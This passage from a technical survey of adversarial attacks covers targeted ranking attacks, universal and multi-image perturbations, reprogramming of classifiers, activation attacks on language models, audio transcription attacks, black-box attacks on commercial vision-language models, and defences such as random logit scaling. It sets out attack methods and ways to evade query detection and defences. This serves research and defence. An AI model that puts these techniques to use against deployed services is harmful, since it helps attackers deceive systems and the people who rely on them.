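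QuadAttacK avoids the problem by splitting each step in two. An image classifier of this kind first turns the picture into a list of features, $h$, and its last layer then computes the scores by simple weighted sums, $z = Ah + b$. The 999 inequalities are complicated conditions on the pixels but straight-line conditions on the features. The attack first finds the nearest feature list that satisfies them:

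$$\text{minimise } \|\hat h - h\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to the 999 inequalities on } A\hat h + b$$

Minimising a squared distance under straight-line conditions is a quadratic programme, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably. The attack then takes one gradient step on the perturbation $\delta$ to move the picture's actual features towards $\hat h$ while keeping the change small:

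$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \gamma\, \nabla_\delta \Big( \lambda\, \|\hat h - h(x+\delta)\|_2 + \|\delta\| \Big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on success relative to keeping the change small. The new picture has new features, so the attack solves the quadratic programme again after each step.

The table gives average success rates using 60 steps on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and five random lists per picture. The second number is the average max norm of the successful perturbations, on a scale from 0 to 1. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, like ViT-B.

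| Classifier | K = 10 | K = 15 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.8%, 0.056 | 94.0%, 0.076 | 25.5%, 0.094 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.6%, 0.050 | 98.5%, 0.068 | 91.8%, 0.091 |
| ViT-B | 84.8%, 0.042 | 70.6%, 0.062 | 59.6%, 0.084 |
| DeiT-S | 97.8%, 0.036 | 93.1%, 0.054 | 75.0%, 0.071 |

Every figure in the table exceeds the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. For ResNet-50 at K = 20, the most altered value in a picture moved by about 24 brightness steps on average, and the root mean square change was about 5 steps. A longer search can find smaller changes. At K = 10, trying nine settings of the trade-off at 60 steps each cut the average Euclidean norm from 5.06 to 1.94, and the success rate stayed above 99%.

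### Thirty places with smaller changes

The smallest suitable change to a picture's features does not always correspond to the smallest suitable change to the picture. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu therefore built a successor, RisingAttacK, that searches for the smallest change to the picture itself (*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, 2025).

At each step, RisingAttacK computes how fast the scores change with each pixel value. To keep this manageable, it tracks only the K chosen labels, the 5K highest-scoring other labels and one number that represents all the rest. For K = 20, that makes 121 scores and 120 ranking conditions. The slopes form a table with 120 rows, one for each condition, and 150,528 columns, one for each pixel value.

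Singular value decomposition then finds 120 directions in the space of pictures, called singular vectors, all at right angles to one another. Each has a number that measures how strongly a step in that direction shifts the ranking conditions. Judging by the slopes, moving the picture at right angles to all 120 adds distortion without affecting the ranking. The attack therefore needs to choose only 120 weights, one per direction, instead of 150,528 pixel changes. It does this with another quadratic programme, trims the most extreme 0.5% of the pixel changes, recomputes the slopes and repeats. Until it finds a picture that gets the chosen ranking, it keeps each step from the current picture as small as it can. After that, it minimises the distance from the original picture instead.

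The next table shows its results with 60 steps, in the same format. DeiT-B is a larger relative of DeiT-S.

| Classifier | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 25 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.4%, 0.017 | 83.1%, 0.028 | 84.2%, 0.039 | 66.4%, 0.051 |
| DenseNet-121 | 100%, 0.024 | 98.1%, 0.047 | 93.7%, 0.075 | 40.7%, 0.105 |
| ViT-B | 99.4%, 0.021 | 98.6%, 0.036 | 99.4%, 0.053 | 95.3%, 0.088 |
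| DeiT-B | >99.9%, 0.016 | 99.6%, 0.028 | 98.5%, 0.048 | 51.5%, 0.080 |

On ResNet-50 and DeiT-B, the average change for a list of 20 labels fits within the usual budget. Halving the number of steps makes a large difference here too, cutting the success rate on ResNet-50 at K = 20 from 83% to 7%.

QuadAttacK matched RisingAttacK's 83% on ResNet-50 at K = 20 when Paniagua and colleagues reran it for the 2025 comparison, up from 25% originally. The rerun used trained weights from a different software library and started the search from the original picture rather than from one with a little noise added. Two copies of the same architecture may therefore differ greatly in how easily an attacker can dictate a long ranking. RisingAttacK's clear advantage at K = 20 was that it changed the picture less, with a max norm of 0.028 against 0.108 for QuadAttacK.

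The 2025 tests used only five random lists of targets, shared by all 1,000 pictures. As a harder case, Paniagua and colleagues also tried the labels that the classifier had scored lowest for each picture, starting with the lowest. At K = 30, this lowered RisingAttacK's success on ResNet-50 from 66% to 53%, but raised it on DenseNet-121 from 41% to 85%. Zhang and Wu had found the lowest-scoring labels harder to reach at K = 5 with a short search. The difficulty seems to depend on the classifier and the list, and researchers have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible lists.

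In the RisingAttacK experiments, K is the length of the list the attacker dictates, such as 20 or 30, and any of the 999 wrong labels can fill a place on it. A press release from North Carolina State University, where the method was developed, could give the wrong impression of K. *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want* quotes Wu as saying that RisingAttacK can affect whether a system recognises any of the "top 20 or 30 targets" from its training.

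### Measuring control in bits

Attacks on different kinds of output need a common measure of control. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Choosing one label out of 1,000 takes $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$ bits. Choosing an ordered list of 20 takes

$$\log_2 (1{,}000 \times 999 \times \dots \times 981) \approx 199 \text{ bits},$$

which corresponds to about $10^{60}$ possible lists. A list of 30 takes about 298 bits, and a complete ranking of all 1,000 labels about 8,530. The best ordered attacks so far therefore control roughly twenty to thirty times as much information as an attack on the top label, but less than 4% of the full ranking.

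Ranking attacks also don't set exact probabilities, so an attacker who needs the classifier to return "dog, 62%" has to solve a different problem. Paniagua and colleagues noticed that when the chosen labels were far from the classifier's original guesses, QuadAttacK often got the order right with only thin margins between neighbouring labels.

### One perturbation for every picture

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single small perturbation could fool a classifier on most pictures. Their condition on such a perturbation $v$ is

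$$\Pr\big[f(x + v) \ne f(x)\big] \ge 1 - \alpha \quad\text{with}\quad \|v\| \le \epsilon,$$

where $x$ is a random natural picture and $\alpha$ is the share of failures the attacker will accept.

To find $v$, the algorithm makes repeated passes through a set of training pictures, taking them one at a time. When the current $v$ doesn't change a picture's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra push that moves the picture across the boundary of its class and adds that push to $v$. If $v$ then exceeds the budget, the algorithm shrinks it back to the limit.

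According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), shared perturbations with a norm of at most 4% of the picture's norm changed the labels of about 80% or more of pictures for the leading classifiers of the time. Computing them from 2,000 pictures was enough to change half the labels. They also worked fairly well on classifiers not used to compute them. An attacker could thus prepare one perturbation in advance and apply it to new pictures.

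The attacker has less control here, because the condition above requires only that the label change, and the attacker doesn't choose the new one. *Universal* means that the perturbation works across pictures, not that it can produce every label. *CD-UAP* (2020) noted a related limitation, that earlier universal attacks didn't let an attacker decide which classes of picture to affect, and proposed a version that does.

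### Many pictures, each with its own chosen label

A shared perturbation can also send each picture to its own target label, as *Multi-attacks* (Stanislav Fort, 2023) demonstrated. Fort took a batch of pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and assigned each one a random target out of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. He then searched for a single perturbation $P$ by adding up the cross-entropy losses for all the targets and using gradient descent on $P$ to lower the total.

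Against ResNet-50, a 200-step search made every picture reach its target in batches of up to about 160. In larger batches, more pictures reached their targets in total, but some failed, probably because the search favoured the easier ones. The limit of 160 therefore applies only to this search, and a longer or better one might exceed it. At 10 bits per picture, the perturbation controlled about 1,600 bits of output, five times as much as a dictated list of 30 labels.

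Fort did not limit the size of the perturbation $P$, and the changes were well above the 8/255 budget. Fort also fitted $P$ to those particular pictures, so the method does not control how new ones are classified. At higher resolution, the attacker could control more pictures at once with a smaller max norm. Averaging the scores of several separately trained networks reduced the number of pictures the attacker could control. Starting from random noise worked as well as starting from real photographs.

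A rough calculation estimates how finely a classifier must divide the space around each picture for one perturbation to give $n$ pictures their chosen labels. Suppose each picture has $N$ regions nearby, each with a label chosen at random from $C$ labels. A random perturbation then gets all $n$ labels right with probability $(1/C)^n$, so $N$ must be at least about $C^n$ for a successful perturbation to exist. With 1,000 labels and 100 pictures, that is $10^{300}$ regions. Real class regions are not random, so the exponent is only a rough guide, but it suggests that adding every misclassified neighbour to the training set is a hopeless defence, as Fort argues.

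Fort designed a single perturbation that gave a picture of an airplane a different chosen label depending on whether it was applied one, two, three, four or five times. In another test, Fort combined two perturbations in different amounts to produce a grid of 288 pictures, in which the positions of the pictures that ResNet-50 labelled "laptop" spelled out "AGI".

### Giving the classifier another job

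In a multi-attack, the attacker chooses every answer in advance. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) removed that requirement in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* by making ImageNet classifiers do tasks whose answers the attacker didn't know.

One task was counting squares. The researchers placed a 36-by-36-pixel picture containing 1 to 10 squares at the centre of a 299-by-299 picture. The border around it held the "program", a pattern of coloured pixels that stayed the same for every input. They assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the numbers 1 to 10, so that "white shark" meant 3 squares and "ostrich" meant 10. They then adjusted the border by gradient descent, without changing the network's weights, until the network's label gave the right count.

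They did the same with the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy for six ImageNet networks. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures come from pictures not used to design the program. Guessing would score about 10% on each task.

| New task | Lowest of six networks | Highest of six networks |
|---|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% | 99.99% |
| MNIST digits | 95.0% | 97.5% |
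| CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| MNIST digits with pixels shuffled | 96.8% | 97.2% |

The last row shows that the new pictures didn't have to look like anything recognizable. Shuffling destroys a digit's strokes, but the accuracy stayed about the same.

This goes beyond what a linear model allows. If the input consists of the small picture $u$ and the program $\theta$, a linear model's score is

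$$w_u \cdot u + w_\theta \cdot \theta.$$

The program adds the same constant to the score for every picture, so it can push the model towards one label but can't change how the model processes $u$. In a deep network, the program and the picture interact, so the border can change how the network processes the centre. Attacks on a single label don't need this interaction, since adding up small effects can explain much of their success.

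Training Inception v3 on attacked pictures, a defence against small perturbations, did little to prevent reprogramming. The reprogrammed network's accuracy on MNIST was 97.5%, the same as without the defence. Elsayed and colleagues point out that this training prepared the network for small changes, whereas the attacker can make the program as large and visible as they like.

Reprogramming mostly failed on networks with random weights. Five of the six scored between 10% and 45% on MNIST, although the sixth reached 93%. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) examines how training affects vulnerability to reprogramming, and notes that Elsayed and colleagues thought the failures might be due to poorly scaled random weights. It also describes later work that reprogrammed ImageNet networks to classify DNA sequences and the sentiment of text.

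Reprogramming harms different people than the other attacks do. Only the attacker uses the output, knowing that "ostrich" means 10, so the wrong label deceives nobody. Elsayed and colleagues think the main danger is that attackers could steal computing power or use a service for tasks its provider forbids.

### How much input buys how much output

An ImageNet classifier has only 1,000 possible labels, which makes it hard to find the point at which an attacker can no longer control the output. Language models allow a cleaner test because each possible continuation of a text can count as a label. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, there are $50{,}304^t$ possible continuations of $t$ tokens.

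In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) varied both the number of input tokens the attacker could tamper with and the number of output tokens the attacker tried to dictate. The model first turns each input token into a list of numbers, its activations. The attacker could add any change to the activations of the first $a$ tokens and wanted the model to continue with an exact, randomly chosen string of $t$ tokens. Fort ran gradient descent for 300 steps and recorded the length $t_{\max}$ at which the attack worked half the time.

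The result was close to a straight line:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa\, \frac{f a}{n}$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the activation numbers the attacker may change, and $n$ is the number of texts that one perturbation must steer to different continuations. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the model. For Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model with 1.4 billion weights, it was about 120 to 130, so an attacker who controlled one token's activations could dictate more than 100 tokens of output.

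One token's activations in that model are 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. An output token carries $\log_2 50{,}304 \approx 15.6$ bits, so 128 of them carry about 2,000 bits. The attacker therefore uses about 16 bits of input for each bit of output. The table shows the same ratio for other models.

| Model | Activation numbers per token | Output tokens per attacked token | Input bits per output bit |
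|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |

Within the Pythia family, the ratio stays between 15 and 25 while the number of weights grows fortyfold. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same design and size but very different ratios, so something about training must also affect the ratio.

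Replacing input tokens gave far less control per token than attacking activations. On Pythia-70M, Fort needed to replace 8 to 12 tokens to dictate one output token. A replaced token carries as much information as a dictated one, so the attack used 8 to 12 bits of input per bit of output, roughly the same ratio as the activation attacks. Fort takes this as evidence that an attacker's power depends mainly on how much input the attacker controls relative to the output.

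That view fits pictures only loosely. With a limit of 8/255 on the change to each value, each of a picture's 150,528 values can take up to 17 levels, which gives the attacker about 615,000 bits. At 25 bits of input per bit of output, that would be enough to dictate the full ranking of 1,000 labels almost three times over. The best ordered attacks dictate about 300 bits, often with larger changes. The gap could come from short searches, or from networks that discard most of the detail in a picture. The comparison is also uneven, because Fort's attacks on language models had no limit on the size of the change.

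Attackers can rarely set a model's activations directly. But systems that accept both pictures and text convert the pictures into activations, so an attacker can use a picture to influence the text a system writes, including captions from commercial models.

### Any sentence from any recording

Speech recognition is the clearest case of dictating a whole sentence. The best earlier attack, Houdini, could only make a recogniser write phrases that sounded like the original. Its creators took this as a sign that speech was much harder to attack than images. Carlini and Wagner (2018) removed this restriction in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, where they attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes recordings, with full access to its weights.

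DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, to a space and to a blank symbol. Software then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks, so the frames `hh-e-ll-lo` become "hello". Many different sequences of frames spell the same sentence, and the network's training loss adds up the probabilities of all of them. Carlini and Wagner chose a sentence and lowered its loss by changing the sound wave directly, while limiting how loud the change could be. Each time the attack succeeded, they tightened the limit and continued.

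The attack worked for every pair of recording and target sentence the researchers tried. The average distortion was −31 decibels relative to the original, which means that the peak amplitude of the added sound was about one thirty-fifth of the recording's. The researchers compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The altered recordings were more than 99.9% similar to the originals.

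Each frame can contribute at most one character, so the attacker can't dictate more than 50 characters per second. That is at most about 240 bits per second if any string of letters and spaces is allowed, although real English sentences carry much less information. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) lists examples from a later attack of the same kind, including one that paired a recording of "this is no place for you" with the target "but finally the merchant appeared and asked the boy to shear four sheep". The target has 71 characters, and each of its three double letters needs a blank frame in between, so it takes at least 74 frames, or about 1.5 seconds of audio.

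The original recording doesn't have to contain speech. Carlini and Wagner hid sentences in music. They also chose silence as the target for recordings of speech, and the recogniser transcribed nothing.

These results hold when the attacker passes the altered file directly to the recogniser. Carlini and Wagner's recordings no longer produced the chosen sentence when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. The attack didn't account for room echo or the limits of the equipment, either of which can change a sound more than the attack did.

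## Commercial models attacked from outside

Most of the attacks described so far require the model's weights. A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights on its own servers, so an outsider has to use one of two kinds of black-box attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on substitute models, whose weights are available, and then submits the altered picture to the hidden model. In a query attack, the attacker submits many slightly different inputs to the hidden model and uses the replies to work out which changes help.

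### Perturbations that carry over

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured how well adversarial images transferred between five ImageNet classifiers: three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They took 100 photographs that all five classified correctly and chose a target label for each that was far in meaning from the true one. They allowed large changes, with a root mean square of about 23 brightness steps, because perturbations of less than 2 steps transferred poorly.

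Perturbations aimed at any wrong label, computed on one network, also fooled each of the other networks on 61% to 95% of the photographs. Perturbations aimed at a chosen label produced it on every photograph for the network they were computed on, but on at most 4% for any other network.

The gradients of the five networks were almost at right angles to each other, but the regions in which each network gave a photograph its true label, such as anemone fish, had similar outlines. An attacker can therefore move the photograph out of that region on all the networks at once, but the region for a particular wrong label lies in a different place for each network.

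To find a place that several networks share, Liu and colleagues attacked four of them together. They searched for an altered picture $x'$ that minimises

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4}\, p^{(i)}_t(x')$$

where $p^{(i)}_t$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the target label. They then tried the picture on the fifth network. The chosen label came up on 38% to 46% of photographs when the fifth network was a ResNet, which had two close relatives among the substitutes, but on only 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. The changes were larger still, at about 30 brightness steps.

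The researchers also submitted the pictures to Clarifai, a commercial service with a different list of labels. Of the targeted pictures computed on several networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 18% received labels close to the target. For pictures computed on VGG-16 alone, only 2% received labels close to the target. The researchers judged closeness by eye. In one success, Clarifai labeled a picture of a pug "sea seal" and "ocean" when the target was "sea lion".

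### Estimating the gradient from replies

If the service returns scores, the attacker can measure the slopes directly. The obvious method is to nudge each value of the picture up and down and see how the score moves, but this takes 536,406 queries for a single gradient of a 299-by-299 picture. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudged all the values at once in random directions instead. Their estimate of the gradient is

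$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[P(t \mid x+\sigma u_i) - P(t \mid x-\sigma u_i)\Big]\,u_i$$

Here $P(t \mid x)$ is the probability the model returns for target label $t$, each $u_i$ is a picture of random noise, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the nudge. Each pair of queries measures the slope along one random direction. The formula weights each direction by its slope and averages the results. The attacker then takes a projected gradient step with $\hat g$ in place of the true gradient.

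The attack used 50 queries, or 25 pairs, for each estimate of the gradient. Because the space has 268,203 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.01 by a rough calculation, where 1 would be a perfect match. The attack still works because small gains add up over a few hundred steps.

The table shows their results on Inception v3 with random target labels and a max-norm budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps.

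| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | about 2.7 million |

The last two attacks start with a photograph that belongs under the target label and change it step by step towards the original picture, keeping the target label ranked first. When the model returns no probability, the attack adds random noise to the picture 50 times and uses the number of times the target label survives as a substitute. A picture deep inside the target region keeps the label more often than one near the edge. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published at about the same time, also starts inside a region with the wrong label and moves along its edge towards the original.

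Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced an attack that does not estimate the gradient. It picks a random direction from a fixed set of perpendicular directions, then adds it to the input or subtracts it, depending on the scores the model returns. It takes fewer than 20 lines of code and works for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

### Skiers labelled "dog"

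Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that recognised thousands of labels. Google had not published a list of them. For each picture, the service returned a varying number of labels with confidence scores that were not probabilities. The researchers tried to make it label a photograph of skiers as "dog", starting their search from a photograph of a dog.

The final picture still looked like the skiers, but the service's top label was "dog", with a score of 91%. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.1 of the brightness range, or about 25 steps. "Snow" was still third on the list at 84%, so part of the true description remained. This was the first targeted attack on the service, and it shows that such an attack is possible, but one photograph and one target aren't enough to estimate a success rate.

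### From labels to descriptions

Many commercial systems now describe pictures in sentences. These vision-language models have no fixed list of labels, so researchers define the target with a second picture. The attack succeeds if the model describes the altered picture as if it were the target picture.

Several earlier transfer attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-4o, and the best succeeded 42% of the time. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, noticed that the failed perturbations looked almost like uniform noise, with no recognisable detail from the target. Their attack, M-Attack, uses three CLIP models as substitutes. A CLIP model turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pictures with similar content get similar lists.

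At each of 300 steps, M-Attack cuts out a random piece covering at least half of the altered picture and enlarges it to full size. It does the same to the target picture. It then adjusts the altered picture's pixels to bring the embeddings of the two enlarged pieces closer together on all three substitutes, within a max-norm budget of 16/255. Matching whole pictures produced the greatest similarity on the substitutes but the fewest successes on commercial models. This suggests that without crops the perturbation fits quirks of the substitutes.

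The attack had a success rate of 95% on GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and 94% on o1, a model trained to reason before answering. The rate was 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack computed the perturbation without querying any of these models.

Li and colleagues had the attacked model caption both the altered picture and the target picture. They then used a language model to score the captions' similarity from 0 to 1 and counted any score above 0.3 as a success. They also wrote keywords for each target by hand, such as "kid, eating, cake". The captions from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 contained every keyword in only 13% to 20% of cases, so the "over 90%" in the paper's title refers to the looser similarity test.

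### Resistance that moved between providers

Two studies from 2026 tested M-Attack and stronger successors on newer models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that M-Attack was inefficient because the gradients from two successive crops were nearly at right angles, even when the crops overlapped heavily. Vision transformers divide a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so shifting a crop slightly changes the content of every patch. Averaging the gradients of ten crops at each step, and aiming at a few pictures similar to the target as well as the target itself, made the direction of the steps more consistent.

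Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, looked for the parts of a picture that most affect the model's answers. Their attack covers 40 regions in turn with a grey patch and asks the model three questions about each version: a neutral one, one about the target, and one that tries to persuade the model to report the target. One more question about the uncovered picture brings the total to 121 queries. The attack concentrates its changes where the answers shifted most, but still computes them on substitute models.

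The table gives success rates at a budget of 16/255 and the usual similarity threshold of 0.3.

| Model | M-Attack | Best attack in the same study | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 73% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 29% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 70% | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
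| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 99% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 78% | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 85% | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87% | 100% | Zhao and colleagues |

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude models were hard to attack and OpenAI's were easy, but the order has since reversed. The three studies used different target pictures and judges, which could explain gaps of a few points but not the much larger changes for Claude and GPT. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lacks whatever made Claude Sonnet 4.6 resist M-Attack.

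Resistance to one attack is also weak evidence of resistance to the next. The best earlier attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 20% of the time, while the attack guided by grey patches succeeded 70% of the time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy still reached 64% against Claude when they put the questions to Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, and never queried Claude.

Each 2026 figure is based on 100 pairs of pictures. Zhao and colleagues report 60%, 68% and 69% in different comparisons for what appears to be the same attack on GPT-6 Astra, so a margin of error of about ten points is sensible. The 73% in the table comes from a version that adds two substitutes of other types.

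*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports a test in which smaller OpenAI models had to say whether a picture matched its caption after an attacker had altered both. An attack called SGA succeeded on about 69% of pairs for GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini, 47% for GPT-5 Mini and 33% for GPT-5 Nano. The GPT-5 models resisted SGA better than the GPT-4.1 models, but GPT-5 was no harder than GPT-4o to fool with M-Attack, so a ranking of models holds only for a particular attack and goal.

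Reasoning has not done much to protect models from these attacks. M-Attack's successor succeeded on 98% of pictures against o3, which can reason about images. In some cases o3's output mentioned suspicious artefacts in the picture but still described the target.

### How close the description has to be

A similarity threshold of 0.3 is lenient. The table shows how often Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack succeeded at stricter thresholds.

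| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

Three people also judged 300 replies without knowing the automatic verdict. They found that 77.7% matched the target, compared with 79.3% under the automatic score, and the two verdicts agreed on 93.7% of individual replies. So the lenient threshold tracks whether a person thinks the description fits the target. The attacker can usually choose the general subject of the description but can't reliably choose its details. That is much less control than in the white-box attacks on speech recognition, where the attacker chose every word.

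The limit on how much each pixel may change matters as much as the threshold. A limit of 16/255 is twice the usual one. At 8/255, the successor to M-Attack succeeded on 44% to 51% of pictures for the GPT-6 models, but on at most 20% at 4/255. No attack that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried at 8/255 had a success rate above 5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Hiding the scores

A provider can try to protect a model by limiting what it returns to users. The simplest limit is to return only the label. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, this raised the median number of queries for a targeted attack by a factor of more than 200, but an attack adapted to label-only output still succeeded 90% of the time. One commercial service charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time. At that price, an attack would cost about $28 if the service returned all the probabilities and about $6,500 if it returned only labels.

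Hiding a model's scores does not stop transfer attacks. The vision-language attacks above worked without any scores because the perturbation came from other models. A model is still vulnerable when its gradient is hidden, so defences that rely on hiding gradients also tend to fail.

### Limiting and watching queries

A query cap would have blocked most of the 2018 attacks, but attackers now need fewer queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports results for several query attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 0.05. Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, fooled the model on every picture with an average of 74 queries. Any wrong label probably counted as success, which partly explains the low average. A cap low enough to stop such an attack would also inconvenience ordinary customers,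 and an attacker relying on transfer needs only one query, to submit the finished picture.

A provider could instead look for the long run of nearly identical pictures that query attacks submit. Ilyas and colleagues estimate each gradient from pictures that differ only by noise of about a quarter of a brightness step. The grey-patch attack also submits one picture over and over with small alterations. An attacker might get around such a detector by querying Qwen3-VL instead of the victim. In tests of the grey-patch attack, this lowered the success rate by only 4 to 6 percentage points and left the provider nothing to detect.

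### Falsifying the scores

Another option is to return misleading scores while keeping the label correct. Adversarial Attack on Attackers, a 2022 defence, adjusts the scores so that the quantity the attacker is trying to lower rises and falls in waves. An attacker who always moves in the direction that lowers it gets stuck in the first trough.

Dashtbani and colleagues wrote Pendulum, an adaptive attack against this defence. If ten steps in a row bring no improvement, the attacker starts climbing instead of descending, and reverses again when climbing stops working. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Pendulum raised the success rate of Square Attack from 46% to 81%, although the average number of queries rose from about 115 to about 2,900. The defence failed because its distortion follows a fixed pattern that an attacker can learn.

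Their own defence, published in July 2026, is random. Random logit scaling multiplies all the raw scores by a number $m$, drawn afresh for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 1,000. The order of the labels can't change, because for any two labels $i$ and $j$ the new probabilities $p'$ satisfy

$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m$$

and a ratio above 1 stays above 1 for every positive $m$. In the invented three-label classifier, the grey picture gets "cat" with 84%. With $m = 0.5$ the same picture gets 63%, and with $m = 2$ it gets 98%. An attacker who changes a pixel and sees the figure fall can't tell whether the pixel or the multiplier was responsible.

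The defence does not reduce accuracy, but it makes the confidence figures less trustworthy. On ResNet-18, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 2.7% to 4.5%. This would matter to a hospital that acts only on confident answers.

The natural adaptive attack is to submit each picture several times and average the replies. The table shows how often Square Attack succeeded with this averaging against ResNet-18 on 2,000 pictures. In a similar test without any defence, it succeeded on every picture.

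| Defence | One query per step | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to the input | 57% | 83% |
| Random noise added inside the network | 59% | 72% |
| Random noise added to the scores | 57% | 70% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40% | 55% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36% | 43% |

Random scaling was the most effective defense, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded even with the wide scaling range. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could eliminate the randomness with enough repeated queries, but argue that this would make the attack expensive and easier to detect.

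Averaging may not be the best way to attack it, however. Multiplying every score by $m$ also multiplies every gap between scores by $m$, so the ratio of two gaps stays the same. In the invented classifier, the gap between "cat" and "dog" is two-thirds of the gap between "cat" and "airplane", whatever the multiplier. An attacker could push that ratio towards zero, where "dog" ties with "cat", without interference from the randomness. In Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, the service returns the scaled scores, so the attacker could calculate the ratio exactly. Rounded probabilities would hide it better, because a large multiplier pushes the top label to 100% and the rest to zero, which is nearly the same as returning only the label.

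Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that random scaling has little effect on attackers who use only labels, because it never changes the label. They say these attacks now take thousands of queries per picture, compared with dozens for the best attacks that use scores.

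## Printed objects and road signs

An attacker who submits a picture to a commercial service controls every value the model receives, but someone who tampers with a road sign can't choose the distance, angle or light in which a camera photographs it.

### What a camera does to a perturbation

The thousands of tiny changes in a small perturbation add up only if each one stays in its place. In the linear example with 150,528 values, changing each value by one brightness step raised the target label's score by 5.9 points relative to the true label's. If the camera sits slightly to one side and the picture shifts by one pixel, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring value's weight instead. If the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated, the changes mostly cancel and the typical gain drops to about 0.015, no better than random noise. If blur replaces each value with the average of a 3-by-3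 block, only a ninth of each change stays in place, and the gain drops to about 0.7.

Real networks aren't this fragile, so part of the effect can survive. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how much survives in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, held roughly straight on in normal indoor light. Software then cropped the pictures out of the photos. The table shows how often the classifier was right when each pixel could change by at most 16 brightness steps, using 102 random pictures per attack. The last column shows the share of successful attacks that printing and photographing undid, so that the classifier gave the correct label again.

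| Attack | Altered files | Photos of altered prints | Photos of unaltered prints | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, any wrong label | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeated steps, any wrong label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps, least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

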